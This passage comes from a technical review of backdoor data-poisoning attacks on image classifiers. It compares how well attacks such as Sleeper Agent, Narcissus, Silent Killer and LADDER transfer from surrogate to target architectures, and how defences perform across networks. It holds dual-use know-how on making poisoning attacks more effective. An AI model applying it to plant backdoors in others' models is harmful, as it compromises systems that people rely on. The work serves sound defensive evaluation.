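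On CIFAR-10, with 5% of the training set poisoned, the attack reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 97.73% on a matched PreAct-ResNet-18. When Huynh and colleagues instead trained the generator against a fixed surrogate trained only on clean data, the ASR was lower, particularly for faint triggers. Since the architecture was held constant, part of the attack's success comes from the surrogate's exposure to poisoned data.

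The third term of the objective largely stops the trigger from working on a clean model, which is important for anyone testing a defence. When Huynh and colleagues removed the term, the trigger reached an ASR of 91.29% on a PreAct-ResNet-18 trained on only clean data. The generator had learned an adversarial perturbation, a change to the input that fools a normally trained model, so the trigger worked without any backdoor. With the term restored, the ASR on the clean model was 6.60%.

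If a defender removed every poisoned image and retrained the model, the ASR of the attack without the third term would stay at about 91%, and the defence would wrongly appear to have failed. Whenever an attack takes its trigger from a surrogate, experimenters should therefore measure that trigger's ASR on a target model trained on clean data. If this baseline is high, much of the attack's ASR comes from the trigger's ability to fool even clean models and can't be credited to poisoning.

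### Three quantities behind transfer

Demontis and colleagues (2019), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, give a more general account of when a surrogate is good enough. Suppose that an attacker changes an input by a small distance ε in the direction that raises the surrogate's loss fastest. The rise in the target's loss is then roughly

ε × (length of the target's gradient) × (cosine of the angle between the surrogate's and target's gradients)

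These are gradients with respect to the input, unlike the weight gradients in Sleeper Agent. The length of the target's gradient shows how sensitive the target is to small input changes, whichever surrogate the attacker uses. The cosine, or gradient alignment, shows how closely the direction of a harmful change for the surrogate matches that for the target. The toy calculation above held the lengths constant and varied only the alignment.

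The third quantity is the variability of the surrogate's loss, which depends only on the surrogate. It measures how much the loss at a given point would change if the surrogate had learned from a different sample of data. If the loss is highly variable, the attacker may find a change that works only because of a quirk in that surrogate. Demontis and colleagues connect this variability with the surrogate's complexity, since more complex models tend to have more variable losses.

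They applied the same analysis to poisoning by taking the gradient of the attacker's objective with respect to a poisoned training point. Their poisoning experiments used availability attacks on fairly simple classifiers such as support vector machines and logistic regression. For these attacks, the best surrogates tended to be regularised about as strongly as the target (regularisation limits a model's complexity during training), and alignment mattered more than variability. The experiments didn't include backdoors in deep networks, so applying the three quantities to a ResNet-18 is an extrapolation.

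Souri and colleagues measured alignment, the cosine between g_train and g_adv, throughout the training of three ResNet-18s. One was trained on clean data, and the other two came from versions of the attack with average ASRs of 33.95% and 85.27%. Alignment was much higher for the more successful version than for the other two models. This fits the idea that alignment drives the attack, but all three models had the same architecture, so it doesn't show that lost alignment explains failures on other architectures.

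### The surrogate's training state

Two surrogates with the same architecture can produce attacks of very different strength if they were trained differently. Sleeper Agent gives the clearest example. In the simplest form of the attack, the attacker trains a surrogate on clean data and keeps its weights fixed while adjusting the perturbations. Souri and colleagues instead paused the adjustment four times, and each time they retrained the surrogate on the current poisoned data and continued with the new weights.

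On CIFAR-10, four rounds of retraining raised the attack success rate on a ResNet-18 target from 63.49% to 85.27%. Eight rounds gave 86.48%, which is no clear improvement on four. On ImageNet, two rounds raised the rate from 22% to 44%. The surrogate's architecture and the number of poisoned images were the same with and without retraining. Each figure has an uncertainty of about six percentage points, partly because the experimenters drew the pairs of classes at random, so the gain from retraining is probably real but its size is uncertain.

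Another comparison in the same paper suggests that the perturbations also depend on the random details of a single training run. Without retraining, perturbations made on four ResNet-18s with different random initialisations gave an ASR of 74.81%, compared with 63.49% for perturbations made on one. The uncertainties of four and six percentage points make this weaker evidence than the retraining result.

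Narcissus is sensitive to training too, though less predictably. Zeng and colleagues varied the number of rounds for which its surrogate trained on the target class, after its first training on other images. With the trigger optimised for 1,000 steps, they obtained these ASRs on CIFAR-10:

| Rounds on the target class | ASR |
|---|---|
| 0 | 85.88% |
| 1 | 90.61% |
| 5 | 97.36% |
| 10 | 85.74% |
| 15 | 83.80% |

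Zeng and colleagues suggest that with too many rounds the surrogate overfits the target-class images. It is then so confident about them that the loss is close to zero, and the attacker has little to optimise. The table fits this explanation, but the pattern was different with only 150 optimisation steps, where one round gave 90.60%, five gave 77.17% and fifteen gave 90.51%. Each figure averages only three runs, so some of the variation may be noise.

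The paper's main result, 97.36%, is the highest of the 20 combinations of rounds and steps in this experiment. Someone who repeats the attack with the same architecture and gets 85% hasn't necessarily made a mistake. That 12-point difference is as large as many of the effects that papers attribute to defences.

Research on adversarial examples, inputs altered to fool a trained model, shows that a better-trained surrogate isn't always more useful to the attacker. In *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, Miller and Vosoughi (2020) saved a ResNet-18 after each epoch of training on CIFAR-10. The network reached its lowest validation loss after 80 to 90 epochs, but the altered images that transferred best were made on versions from about epochs 20 to 40. One standard attack reduced a separately trained ResNet-18's accuracy to 15.63% when the images were made on the fully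 trained surrogate, and to 2.23% when they were made on the best earlier version. For a GoogLeNet target, the accuracies were 26.64% and 5.62%.

Miller and Vosoughi attribute this to a smoother loss in the undertrained network, with fewer local peaks where an attack can get stuck. This agrees with Demontis and colleagues' point about variability. The effect was smaller on ImageNet, and with MobileNetV2 as the surrogate, the fully trained version did slightly better on three of five targets. Miller and Vosoughi's experiments involved no poisoning. An attacker who alters test inputs faces a network that has finished learning, but a backdoor attacker has to anticipate how a network will learn from altered data. The best stopping point may well be different for the two. Stopping early helped in Miller and Vosoughi's experiments, while further training on the poisoned data helped in Souri and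 colleagues'.

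## Measuring transfer from the surrogate to other target models

Measuring how much an attack depends on its surrogate takes more than a single ASR. The experimenter has to vary the surrogate and the target model separately and report the results in a table with one row for each surrogate and one column for each target.

### Filling in the table

The experimenter chooses a few architectures and uses each as both a surrogate and a target. For each surrogate, they craft a poisoned dataset with the same target class, number of poisoned images and perturbation limit. They then train every target from scratch on every dataset and record the ASR and clean accuracy. With three architectures, this takes three rounds of crafting and nine training runs, or 15 and 45 with five repeats.

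In the diagonal cells, the surrogate and target share an architecture. Each target must still start from new random weights, so that the results measure what an attacker gains from knowing the architecture, not from having the trained network. Many papers call this the grey-box setting and the mismatched cells the black-box setting.

For attacks on a single source class, every cell needs to use the same pairs of source and target classes. Souri and colleagues drew their pairs at random and note that the ASR depends greatly on them. With a matched VGG11, their Sleeper Agent attack reached an ASR of 75.15% in one experiment and 86.60% in another. If two cells use different pairs, a gap of 11 points between them may have nothing to do with the surrogate.

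The table should also include the two baselines described earlier. The first is a row for an attack that needs no surrogate, such as BadNets. The second applies only if the surrogate supplies the trigger, and is that trigger's ASR on clean versions of each target. All the results in the table are for undefended models, and adding a defence raises separate problems.

### Four summaries

Let a(s, t) be the ASR on target t of poisoned samples crafted on surrogate s. Four summaries are useful:

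matched mean = average of a(t, t) over all targets

mismatched mean = average of a(s, t) over all pairs in which s and t differ

worst case = lowest a(s, t) among those pairs

transfer ratio = a(s, t) / a(t, t)

"Worst case" here means worst for the attacker. This case matters when testing a defence because it gives the defence the least to remove.

The transfer ratio is a target's ASR with a mismatched surrogate divided by its ASR with a matched one. If MobileNetV2 learns most backdoors less readily than ResNet-18 does, its ASR will be low whichever surrogate the attacker used, and the division largely removes this effect. A ratio of 1 means that the two surrogates worked equally well, and a ratio above 1 means that the mismatched one worked better.

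The ratio of mismatched to matched ASR is not very useful when the matched ASR is close to zero. Zeng and colleagues measured an ASR of 6.00% for Sleeper Agent with a matched ResNet-18 and only 25 poisoned CIFAR-10 images. A mismatched ASR of 3% would give a ratio of 0.5, even though both attacks would have failed. The ratio is also uninformative when every ASR is close to 100%, so reports should always give both ASRs beside it.

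### Sleeper Agent: a large loss

Sleeper Agent, from 2021, gives each poisoned image a faint perturbation that aligns two gradients on the surrogate. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and one surrogate network, which the attacker retrained four times in the baseline experiments, Souri and colleagues report these ASRs:

| Surrogate | Target: ResNet-18 | Target: MobileNetV2 | Target: VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|
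| ResNet-18 | 85.27% | 29.10% | 31.96% |
| MobileNetV2 | – | 72.92% | – |
| VGG11 | 57.47% | – | 75.15% |

The matched mean is 77.8%. The mismatched mean is 39.5%, but it covers only three of the six possible pairs, and the worst case so far is 29.10%.

For poisoned images made on ResNet-18, the transfer ratio is 0.40 on MobileNetV2 (29.10/72.92) and 0.43 on VGG11 (31.96/75.15). Dividing instead by the 85.27% that the same images achieved on ResNet-18 would give 0.34 and 0.37, but it would wrongly count part of the difference between the targets as a failure of transfer.

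The ratios are not precise to two decimal places. The matched ASRs have uncertainties of about six points, and if the mismatched ASRs have similar uncertainties, each ratio has a standard error of about 0.09. The gap between 0.40 and 0.43 is too small to be meaningful given this error. With the matched ASRs from the paper's other experiment, the ratios are 0.38 and 0.37, which reverses their order. With either set of matched ASRs, the attack lost more than half of its ASR.

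Transfer was better in the other direction. Images made on VGG11 gave an ASR of 57.47% on ResNet-18, a ratio of 0.67. The difference between 0.67 and 0.43 is about twice its standard error under the same assumption, so transfer between the two networks is probably asymmetric. Testing only one direction may therefore not show how well images transfer in the other.

Someone who crafts the attack on a ResNet-18 and then evaluates a defence on a MobileNetV2 starts from an ASR of about 29% instead of 73%, even before applying the defence.

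### Ensembles of surrogates

An attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture can craft poisoned samples on several networks at once. Souri and colleagues tried this with three mixtures of architectures, and the results below include their single ResNet-18 for comparison:

| Surrogates | Rounds of retraining | ResNet-18 | MobileNetV2 | VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18 | 4 | 85.27% (matched) | 29.10% | 31.96% |
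| Two MobileNetV2s and two ResNet-34s | 0 | 70.30% | – | 46.48% |
| Four networks, without the target's architecture | 0 | 63.11% | 42.40% | 55.28% |
| Six networks, including the target's architecture | 0 | 68.46% | 67.28% | 85.37% |

The four-network ensembles did better than the single ResNet-18 on MobileNetV2 and VGG11, but the number of surrogates, their architectures and the use of retraining all changed at once. Omitting retraining may have put the ensembles at a disadvantage, since the matched ASR on ResNet-18 was about 22 points lower without it. Alternatively, retraining may have fitted the perturbations so closely to ResNet-18 that they transferred less well, so omitting it would explain part of the ensembles' gain. Testing transfer from a single ResNet-18 without retraining would help to distinguish these possibilities.

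The change in retraining also makes it difficult to choose a denominator. The mixed ensemble reached 63.11% on ResNet-18. Dividing this by the matched result with four rounds of retraining gives a ratio of 0.74. Dividing it by the matched result for a single surrogate without retraining (63.49%) gives 0.99, and dividing it by the result for four ResNet-18s without retraining (74.81%) gives 0.84. The last comparison is the fairest because it keeps both the number of networks and the retraining the same.

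For the other targets, comparing results from different papers could be misleading. The later paper *Silent Killer* (Lederer, Maimon and Rokach, 2023) reran Sleeper Agent with one matched surrogate and no retraining. The ASR was 57.42% on ResNet-18, 15.00% on MobileNetV2 and 25.25% on VGG11. Dividing Souri and colleagues' ensemble result for MobileNetV2 by the matched result of 15.00% would give a ratio of 2.8, which mostly reflects the weakness of the matched attack.

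Comparing the last two rows of the table avoids the problem, since neither involves retraining. Adding the target's architecture raised the ASR by 25 points on MobileNetV2 and 30 points on VGG11, but by only five on ResNet-18. The ensembles also grew from four networks to six, but size alone is unlikely to explain such different gains. Including the target's architecture seems to matter a great deal for two of the three targets.

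An attacker can also build an ensemble from several copies of the same architecture, but this helps less once the attacker retrains them. With four rounds of retraining, matched ASR was 85.27% for one ResNet-18, 87.40% for two and 88.45% for four, and these differences are well within the uncertainty.

### Narcissus: no average loss

The results for Narcissus, from 2022, are very different. Its trigger makes the surrogate more confident that images from the target class belong there. Zeng and colleagues poisoned 25 CIFAR-10 images and tested ResNet-18, GoogLeNet (an older network that applies filters of several sizes side by side) and EfficientNet-B0 (a small network that automated search helped to design):

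| Surrogate | Target: GoogLeNet | Target: ResNet-18 | Target: EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 100.00% | 99.50% | 100.00% |
| ResNet-18 | 99.55% | 97.36% | 99.97% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 100.00% | 82.05% | 87.82% |

The table's rows must be surrogates, because Zeng and colleagues write that GoogLeNet was the best surrogate for every target. If the rows were targets, EfficientNet-B0 would instead be the best surrogate for ResNet-18. Such tables should label both axes, since swapping them would reverse the conclusion about which network is a poor surrogate.

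The mean ASR is 95.1% with matched surrogates and 96.8% with mismatched ones, so a mismatch did not reduce the ASR on average. In the worst mismatched case, the ASR is 82.05%, a transfer ratio of 0.84. On EfficientNet-B0, both mismatched surrogates did better than the matched one, with ratios of 1.14. The matched ASR is therefore not an upper limit for attacks on a given target.

The ASRs in the table vary little, which the means alone do not show. Six of the nine are at least 99.5%, and the two lowest both come from the EfficientNet-B0 surrogate. Without that row, all the ASRs lie between 97.36% and 100%. Each figure is the average of three runs. The attacker also tripled the trigger's strength at test time, which pushes the ASRs towards 100%.

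Lederer and colleagues tested Narcissus without the strengthening, on their own pairs of classes and with 1% of the training set poisoned. When the surrogate and target had the same architecture, the attack success rate (ASR) was 59.06% on ResNet-18, 85.00% on MobileNetV2 and 77.56% on VGG11. A transfer table under those conditions would be more informative, because the ASR is far enough below 100% that a loss from mismatched architectures would be easier to detect.

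### A drop without a matched control

The label-consistent attack, which makes target-class images harder to classify and then adds a fixed trigger, also appears to transfer badly. In *Towards Sample-specific Backdoor Attack with Clean Labels via Attribute Trigger*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2023) used a VGG-16 to poison 8% of CIFAR-10. The attack success rate was 86.99% on a VGG-16 target and 65.78% on a ResNet-18, a drop of 21 points. Clean accuracy was almost the same on both. Zhu and colleagues attribute the drop to the adversarial perturbations, which depend on the model used to make them.

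That explanation is plausible, but the experiment covers only one row of the table. The transfer ratio for the ResNet-18 target is unknown because it requires a test with poisoned images crafted on a ResNet-18. If such images also gave an ASR of about 66%, the mismatch would not have reduced the ASR, and ResNet-18 would be harder to attack in this way. If they gave 87%, the ratio would be 0.76 and the explanation would hold.

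Other results in the same paper show that the targets can differ this much without any surrogate. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, dirty-label WaNet, whose warping trigger doesn't come from a surrogate, had an ASR of 76.42% on VGG-16 and 40.82% on ResNet-18. ResNet-18 isn't always the harder target, since an attack that uses a universal adversarial perturbation as its trigger had a slightly higher ASR on ResNet-18 (19.06%) than on VGG-16 (16.28%). How readily a target learns a backdoor depends on the attack, so a BadNets row in the table is a useful warning but can't replace the matched control.

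### Silent Killer: the wrong surrogate for one target

Lederer and colleagues' attack, Silent Killer, resembles Sleeper Agent, but the attacker designs the trigger as well as the poisoned images. The attacker first searches for a single faint perturbation, used as the trigger, that makes a clean surrogate assign source-class images to the target class. The attacker then perturbs target-class images by gradient alignment, as in Sleeper Agent, but does not retrain the surrogate.

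With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and 24 random pairs of classes, Lederer and colleagues report these average ASRs:

| Surrogate | Target: ResNet-18 | Target: VGG11 | Target: MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 90.65% | 81.60% | 90.92% |
| VGG11 | 76.97% | 98.51% | 95.56% |
| MobileNetV2 | 32.44% | 77.53% | 98.52% |

The mean is 95.9% for matched attacks and 75.8% for mismatched ones, but the loss varies widely between model pairs. Transfer ratios range from 0.97, for VGG11 to MobileNetV2, down to 0.36, for MobileNetV2 to ResNet-18. In the opposite direction, from ResNet-18 to MobileNetV2, the ratio is 0.92. An experiment that used only ResNet-18 as the surrogate would therefore have missed the lowest ratio.

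Some of this apparent transfer may not involve a backdoor, since a trigger designed to fool one clean network may also fool others. Lederer and colleagues plot the trigger's ASR without poisoning as a separate baseline, but the transfer results include whatever the trigger achieves on its own. To isolate the backdoor's transfer, the experimenter would need the clean-model ASR for every pair of surrogate and target.

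### LADDER: a table with no room for differences

The table in *LADDER* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) includes a vision transformer. The attack changes a few low-frequency components of each image, which spreads a faint pattern over the whole picture. The attacker starts with a set of candidate triggers, trains a surrogate on data containing each one, and keeps and recombines those that best balance effectiveness, stealth and resistance to image processing. This search doesn't use the surrogate's gradients.

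Liu and colleagues used VGG16, ResNet-18, GoogLeNet and a ViT as both surrogates and targets. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was between 99.07% and 99.97% for all 16 surrogate-target pairs, and the mean was slightly higher when the two models differed than when they matched. They conclude that the attack isn't sensitive to the combination of models.

The data fit that conclusion but would also fit many others. LADDER is a dirty-label attack with a default poisoning rate of 5%, which is 2,500 CIFAR-10 images. In the paper's main experiments at that rate, BadNets reached 98.24% ASR with a fixed patch and no surrogate. If an arbitrary trigger works that well, a trigger from a poor surrogate probably will too, so the table can't show which surrogates were poor. Lowering the poisoning rate until the matched ASR fell to perhaps 70% or 80% would make the test much more sensitive.

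The table shows that a transformer can learn the trigger about as reliably as the convolutional networks, even though its clean accuracy was only 82–83%, compared with more than 91% for the others. The targets' architecture mattered little for this attack when there were enough mislabelled examples.

### When the surrogate makes only part of the difference

In *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (2025), one trigger sends images from different classes to different target classes. The attacker uses the surrogate only to measure how similar the classes are, not to design the trigger. The attacker then groups similar classes and assigns each group a distant target class.

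The experiment described earlier, which fixed a ResNet-18 target and varied the surrogate, used five target classes on CIFAR-10. At five poisoning rates from 0.2% to 1%, every result was within 3.28 points of the result for the matched surrogate. The largest loss was at 0.2%, where a VGG-16 surrogate trained with a different optimiser gave 69.7%, compared with 73.0% for the matched surrogate, a transfer ratio of 0.95.

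The ratio makes the surrogate's role look safer than it is, because most of the ASR doesn't depend on the surrogate. At the same poisoning rate, the attack reached 50.7% with a random assignment of classes. The matched surrogate therefore added 22.3 points and the mismatched one 19.0, so about 85% of the surrogate's contribution transferred:

(69.7 − 50.7) / (73.0 − 50.7) ≈ 0.85

This is still good transfer, and the loss may be partly noise, since the two surrogates' results have standard deviations of one to two points. But the calculation is worth doing for any attack that would partly work without its surrogate. For sample selection, the baseline is the ASR with randomly chosen images, which was 30.81% in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues described earlier. If a mismatched selector gave 60% and a matched one gave 90%, the ordinary ratio would be 0.67, but only about half of the benefit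 of selection would have transferred.

Because the surrogate has such limited influence, agreement between surrogates is also weaker evidence about other attacks. VGG-16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet-18 may all represent cats as more similar to dogs than to lorries, yet have quite different gradients. The result supports using a mismatched surrogate to group classes, but it provides little evidence on whether one would work for perturbing images.

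*IU*, the 2026 attack with a nearly invisible trigger, had an ASR of 75.4% when transferred from a convolutional surrogate to a vision transformer. That is high for such a large change in architecture, but showing whether the transfer reduced the ASR would require a comparison with the same attack crafted on a transformer.

### What predicts good transfer

The results differ enough between attacks that no single number can stand for "transfer from ResNet-18":

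| Attack | Matched mean | Mismatched mean | Worst case | Transfer ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleeper Agent (three of six mismatched pairs) | 77.8% | 39.5% | 29.10% | 0.40–0.67 |
| Silent Killer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 32.44% | 0.36–0.97 |
| Narcissus | 95.1% | 96.8% | 82.05% | 0.84–1.14 |
| LADDER | 99.5% | 99.6% | 99.07% | 0.99–1.01 |

If the explanation is architectural similarity, the matched surrogate should give the highest ASR in each column, followed by related networks. Zeng and colleagues argue instead that the surrogate's performance on the learning task matters more than its similarity to the target, in which case the same surrogate should be best in every column. The type of attack may also matter more than either, because attacks use the surrogate in very different ways.

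Zeng and colleagues support their view with the Narcissus table. GoogLeNet was the best surrogate for every target, though it tied with EfficientNet-B0 when GoogLeNet was also the target. It was also the most accurate of the three architectures when all were trained the same way. They reason that a more accurate network extracts better features of the target class, which produce a better trigger. A surrogate with the target's own architecture was clearly not the best for ResNet-18 or EfficientNet-B0, which counts against similarity as the main factor.

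The evidence for accuracy is weaker. GoogLeNet beat ResNet-18 by at most 2.14 points, and most of the remaining variation comes from EfficientNet-B0, which may have done badly for other reasons. Zeng and colleagues chose the number of training rounds and optimisation steps in an experiment where changing them moved the ASR by more than 10 points. Much of the gap could arise if those settings suited ResNet-18 better than EfficientNet-B0. The accuracy figures are also for architectures trained on an ordinary dataset, whereas the Narcissus surrogate learned from other images and then from the target class alone.

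The Silent Killer results offer a better test because they vary more. In all three columns, the matched surrogate gave the highest ASR. Accuracy can't explain this, since the VGG11s were the most accurate networks in Lederer and colleagues' experiments, at about 86%, yet they were worse surrogates than the matched architecture for ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2 targets. Among the mismatched surrogates, however, the more accurate architecture did better in each column. VGG11 beat MobileNetV2 by 45 points on ResNet-18 targets, while the other two differences were only four to five points. The results therefore give some support to both explanations, but with only three architectures, accuracy could easily coincide with some other property, such as MobileNetV2's unusual convolutions.

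Sleeper Agent doesn't report results from two different mismatched single surrogates for any target, so its table doesn't allow a direct test of the accuracy explanation. It does show that similarity alone can't explain transfer. The transfer ratio was 0.67 from VGG11 to ResNet-18 but 0.43 in the other direction, although the similarity between the two networks is the same both ways. VGG11 was the better surrogate despite its lower clean accuracy (89.00% against 92.31%). The ensemble results give the similarity explanation some support. The mixture of MobileNetV2 and ResNet-34 did much better on ResNet-18, a close relative of ResNet-34, than on VGG11, although ResNet-18 was also the easier target in the matched baseline.

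Comparing Sleeper Agent and Silent Killer on the same pair of networks gives the clearest evidence that transfer depends on the attack. From ResNet-18 to MobileNetV2, the transfer ratio was 0.40 for Sleeper Agent and 0.92 for Silent Killer. Both experiments used CIFAR-10, gradient alignment, a 1% poisoning rate and the same perturbation limit for the poisoned images. Because the networks were the same in both experiments, the similarity of their architectures can't explain the difference.

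Trigger design is a likely cause of the difference, since Sleeper Agent uses an arbitrary patch and Silent Killer uses an optimised perturbation. But the experiments also differed in retraining and in how well the networks learned. ResNet-18's clean accuracy on the poisoned data was about 92% in one experiment and 84% in the other. Silent Killer's ratio may also include some success against clean models. Training the target models the same way for both attacks and subtracting the clean-model ASR would show how much of the difference is due to the attacks themselves.

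The remaining tables can't settle the dispute. In LADDER and the all-to-X experiment, the surrogate made too little difference to test any explanation, and Zhu and colleagues' two results don't separate the surrogate's effect from the target's. A better experiment would include at least two networks from each of several families and enough variation in ASR to rank the surrogates. It would also compare versions of a single architecture saved at different points in training, to vary accuracy while keeping similarity fixed. Miller and Vosoughi varied accuracy this way for adversarial examples and found that less accurate versions of ResNet-18 often transferred better, the opposite of what Zeng and colleagues' explanation would predict for backdoors.

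## Repeating the defence test on models other than ResNet-18

The choice of target model can change both the undefended ASR and how well a defence works, even when neither the attacker nor the defender uses a surrogate. Repeating a ResNet-18 test on other networks shows directly how far the result extends.

### ASR before any defence

In *BackdoorBench*, Wu and colleagues tested five attacks on PreAct-ResNet-18, VGG-19 with batch normalisation, and ConvNeXt-tiny, a newer convolutional network that borrows design ideas from transformers. Blended had a similar ASR on all three networks, while BadNets did especially well on VGG-19. The other three attacks were SSBA, WaNet and BppAttack, which reduces the number of colours in an image. These attacks use triggers that change each image differently, and they generally did worse on VGG-19 than on the other two networks.

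The 2025 review by Abad and colleagues gives exact figures for four networks. These are the averages on CIFAR-100 without a defence, for the three attacks whose triggers don't come from a surrogate:

| Target | Clean accuracy, no attack | BadNets ASR | Blended ASR | WaNet ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 76.87% | 97.41% | 51.24% | 47.87% |
| DenseNet-121 | 79.09% | 99.33% | 49.62% | 45.29% |
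| VGG-19 | 72.44% | 98.04% | 37.02% | 34.15% |
| ViT-B/16 | 91.09% | 98.93% | 99.46% | 45.50% |

Before any defence is applied, the choice of network hardly affects the attack success rate (ASR) of BadNets, but the ASR of Blended is 37% on VGG-19 and 99% on the vision transformer. These figures seem to be averages over poisoning rates from 0.5% to 20%, so an ASR near 50% could mean that the attack mostly failed at the low rates and nearly always worked at the high ones.

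The transformer's clean accuracy suggests that it was pre-trained on a much larger dataset, since transformers trained only on small datasets usually do far worse. If so, the last row differs from the others in pre-training as well as architecture, and the table can't show which difference made Blended so effective. The gap also depends on the dataset. On ImageNet-1K, Blended's ASR was 90.78% on the transformer and between 84.67% and 89.79% on the other networks.

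### The conflicting results on VGG

An earlier paper by Abad and colleagues, *A Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Trigger Characteristics in Image Classification* (2023), found VGG-19 the easiest network to backdoor in most settings. It also tested ResNet-152, GoogLeNet and AlexNet, an older and shallower network. VGG-19's lead was clearest on CIFAR-10 and at the lowest poisoning rate, 0.5%. At higher rates, ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet were nearly as easy to backdoor, while AlexNet resisted the attack on all three datasets.

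In *EmInspector*, Qian, Wu and colleagues (2024) found the opposite in federated self-supervised learning, where many clients train copies of a network on their own unlabelled images and a server averages the copies. Malicious clients, 20% of the total, trained their copies to produce similar representations for images with the trigger and images of the target class. On CIFAR-10, the ASR was 96.89% on ResNet-18, 85.14% on ResNet-34, 88.93% on ResNet-50 and 43.99% on VGG-19.

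Both experiments used VGG-19, but they differed in almost every other respect. The 2023 paper used networks pretrained on ImageNet and froze nearly all their layers, so in most of the networks only the last layer and the batch normalisation could change. Its attacker could alter images and labels but not the training, whereas Qian and colleagues' attacker controlled the training on the malicious clients. Qian and colleagues' VGG-19 also learned the ordinary task badly, with a clean accuracy of 46.85%, compared with 68–70% for the ResNets. A network that represents ordinary images poorly may also represent the trigger poorly, so the low ASR may have nothing to do with VGG's design.

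Each paper offers an explanation that the other's results cast doubt on. Abad and colleagues suggest that larger networks have more capacity to learn a backdoor, and VGG-19 had the most neurons of their four models. But the smallest of Qian and colleagues' ResNets had the highest ASR. Qian and colleagues suggest that skip connections help a network link the trigger to the target class, but VGG-19, which has none, was the easiest to attack in the 2023 paper.

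The result also depends on how much of the network is trained. When the experimenters froze AlexNet's layers in the same way as the other networks' layers, its ASR was close to zero. It started to learn the backdoor only when they retrained its whole classifier section. They therefore doubt that AlexNet's small size fully explains its resistance, and suspect that dropout (which randomly switches off neurons during training) may play a part.

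Whether VGG networks are more or less vulnerable than ResNets depends on the attack, the training method and probably the dataset. Even for WaNet, VGG did worse in *BackdoorBench* and much better in Zhu and colleagues' experiment on an ImageNet subset. Experimenters have to measure the undefended ASR on a new target because they can't predict it from the architecture.

### Defences on four architectures

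The 2025 review is the broadest test of defences across architectures among the studies discussed here. Abad and colleagues ran 15 defences on the four networks in the table above, using three datasets (MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K). They tested the defences against five attacks (BadNets, Blended, WaNet, Narcissus and AdvDoor, whose trigger is a universal adversarial perturbation) and on unpoisoned data.

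Results differed most between architectures for Trap-and-Replace, which tries to confine the backdoor to one part of the network and then replaces that part. On CIFAR-100, the average ASR after the defence was about 7% on DenseNet-121, with clean accuracy around 63%. On ViT-B/16, clean accuracy stayed fairly high, but the ASR was still about 51%.

Stronger attacks on the transformer don't seem to explain why the defence did worse there. The undefended ASRs of all five attacks, averaged with equal weight, are about 75% on DenseNet-121 and 77% on ViT-B/16, so the defence lowered the ASR by roughly 68 and 26 points respectively. These figures are approximate because some runs failed and the attacks may not have had equal weight. The mix of attacks also differed, since Blended was much stronger on the transformer and Narcissus much weaker. Still, differences in the undefended ASRs are unlikely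 to explain a 44-point gap after the defence. Abad and colleagues see the gap as a sign that the defence is tuned to convolutional networks.

On MNIST, the difference showed up in clean accuracy instead, so comparing only ASRs would have missed it. Many defences kept clean accuracy high on the three convolutional networks but lowered it substantially on the transformer.

Two defences, Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) and PDB, did fairly well on the convolutional networks. NAD fine-tunes a model on clean images with guidance from a second copy, and PDB plants the defender's own harmless backdoor during training. With NAD, these networks had an attack success rate (ASR) of about 25% on CIFAR-100 and clean accuracy between the mid-60s and mid-70s.

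NAD's success did not extend to ImageNet-1K, where its average clean accuracy was about 0.1%, the same as random guessing among 1,000 classes. Its ASR was about 50% even when the training data contained no poison, presumably because some of the models assigned every image to the target class. ASR therefore can't show whether a model this inaccurate has a backdoor.

Meta-Sift, which looks for a clean subset of the data before training, was the only defence that worked well on ImageNet-1K. It reduced the average ASR to 1% or less on all four architectures and kept clean accuracy at roughly 66–80%. This is good evidence that the ImageNet-1K result doesn't depend on ResNet-18. But on CIFAR-100 it left clean accuracy at about 12%, and the ASR rose from 8.3% at the lowest poisoning rate to 68.3% at the highest. Experimenters need to vary both architecture and dataset, because a defence can work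 across architectures on one dataset and fail on another.

Abad and colleagues also tested three detectors on ten poisoned models. Detectors check whether a finished model has a backdoor. Neural Cleanse and Unicorn search for a trigger that would explain the model's behaviour, and BAN looks for an unusual response to noise added to the neurons. The detectors did slightly better on average on ResNet-18, but with only ten models this is weak evidence of a real difference. The choice of attack seems to have mattered more. The detectors caught successful BadNets and AdvDoor attacks on several architectures but missed successful Narcissus attacks.

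### Default settings and missing repeats

The review's use of default settings may understate how well some defences work, but probably not equally across architectures. Most defence papers use ResNets, so the defaults are more likely to suit a ResNet-18 than a transformer. The 51% that Trap-and-Replace left on ViT-B/16 could therefore come from a flaw in the method or from settings that nobody had adjusted for transformers.

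Someone who wants to download a defence and run it on a transformer mainly needs to know how it performs with its default settings, because that is the result they will get. But testing the claim that the method can't protect transformers would require tuning the defence on each network with the same effort, using data separate from the final test.

Abad and colleagues repeated their measurements ten times only for ResNet-18, with BadNets at a 0.5% poisoning rate on CIFAR-100. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the ASR fluctuated strongly for more than half of them. They give no comparable estimate for the other networks, so small differences between architectures in this study could easily be noise. The Trap-and-Replace gap is less likely to be noise, since it is large and the figures are averages over several attacks and poisoning rates.

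### Defences reported as stable

Some recent papers report much steadier results. Guo, Pintor and colleagues (2025) propose PGRL, a defence that trains a clean model directly on poisoned data, in *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks*. They claim it is more robust than eight existing defences across diverse architectures. In their main comparison, PGRL kept accuracy above 90% and attack success rate (ASR) below 10% for all three attacks, while every other defence had an ASR above 60% on at least one.

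The defender first trains the network briefly on ten trusted images per class. The method then averages the network's features for each class to get a prototype, and gives each training image a provisional label based mainly on the closest prototype. If that label differs from the one in the dataset, the method leaves the image out of that training step. A second component gives negative weights to images whose features lie far from the trusted ones, which makes the network unlearn them.

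PGRL needs both components because poisoned images behave differently depending on the strength of the attack. Guo and colleagues observe that a network learns a strong backdoor before it learns the ordinary classes. The provisional labels of poisoned images then match the attacker's labels, so checking labels fails, but the second component can find the images because they lie apart from the others in the feature space. With a weak backdoor, the network learns the ordinary classes first, so checking labels works.

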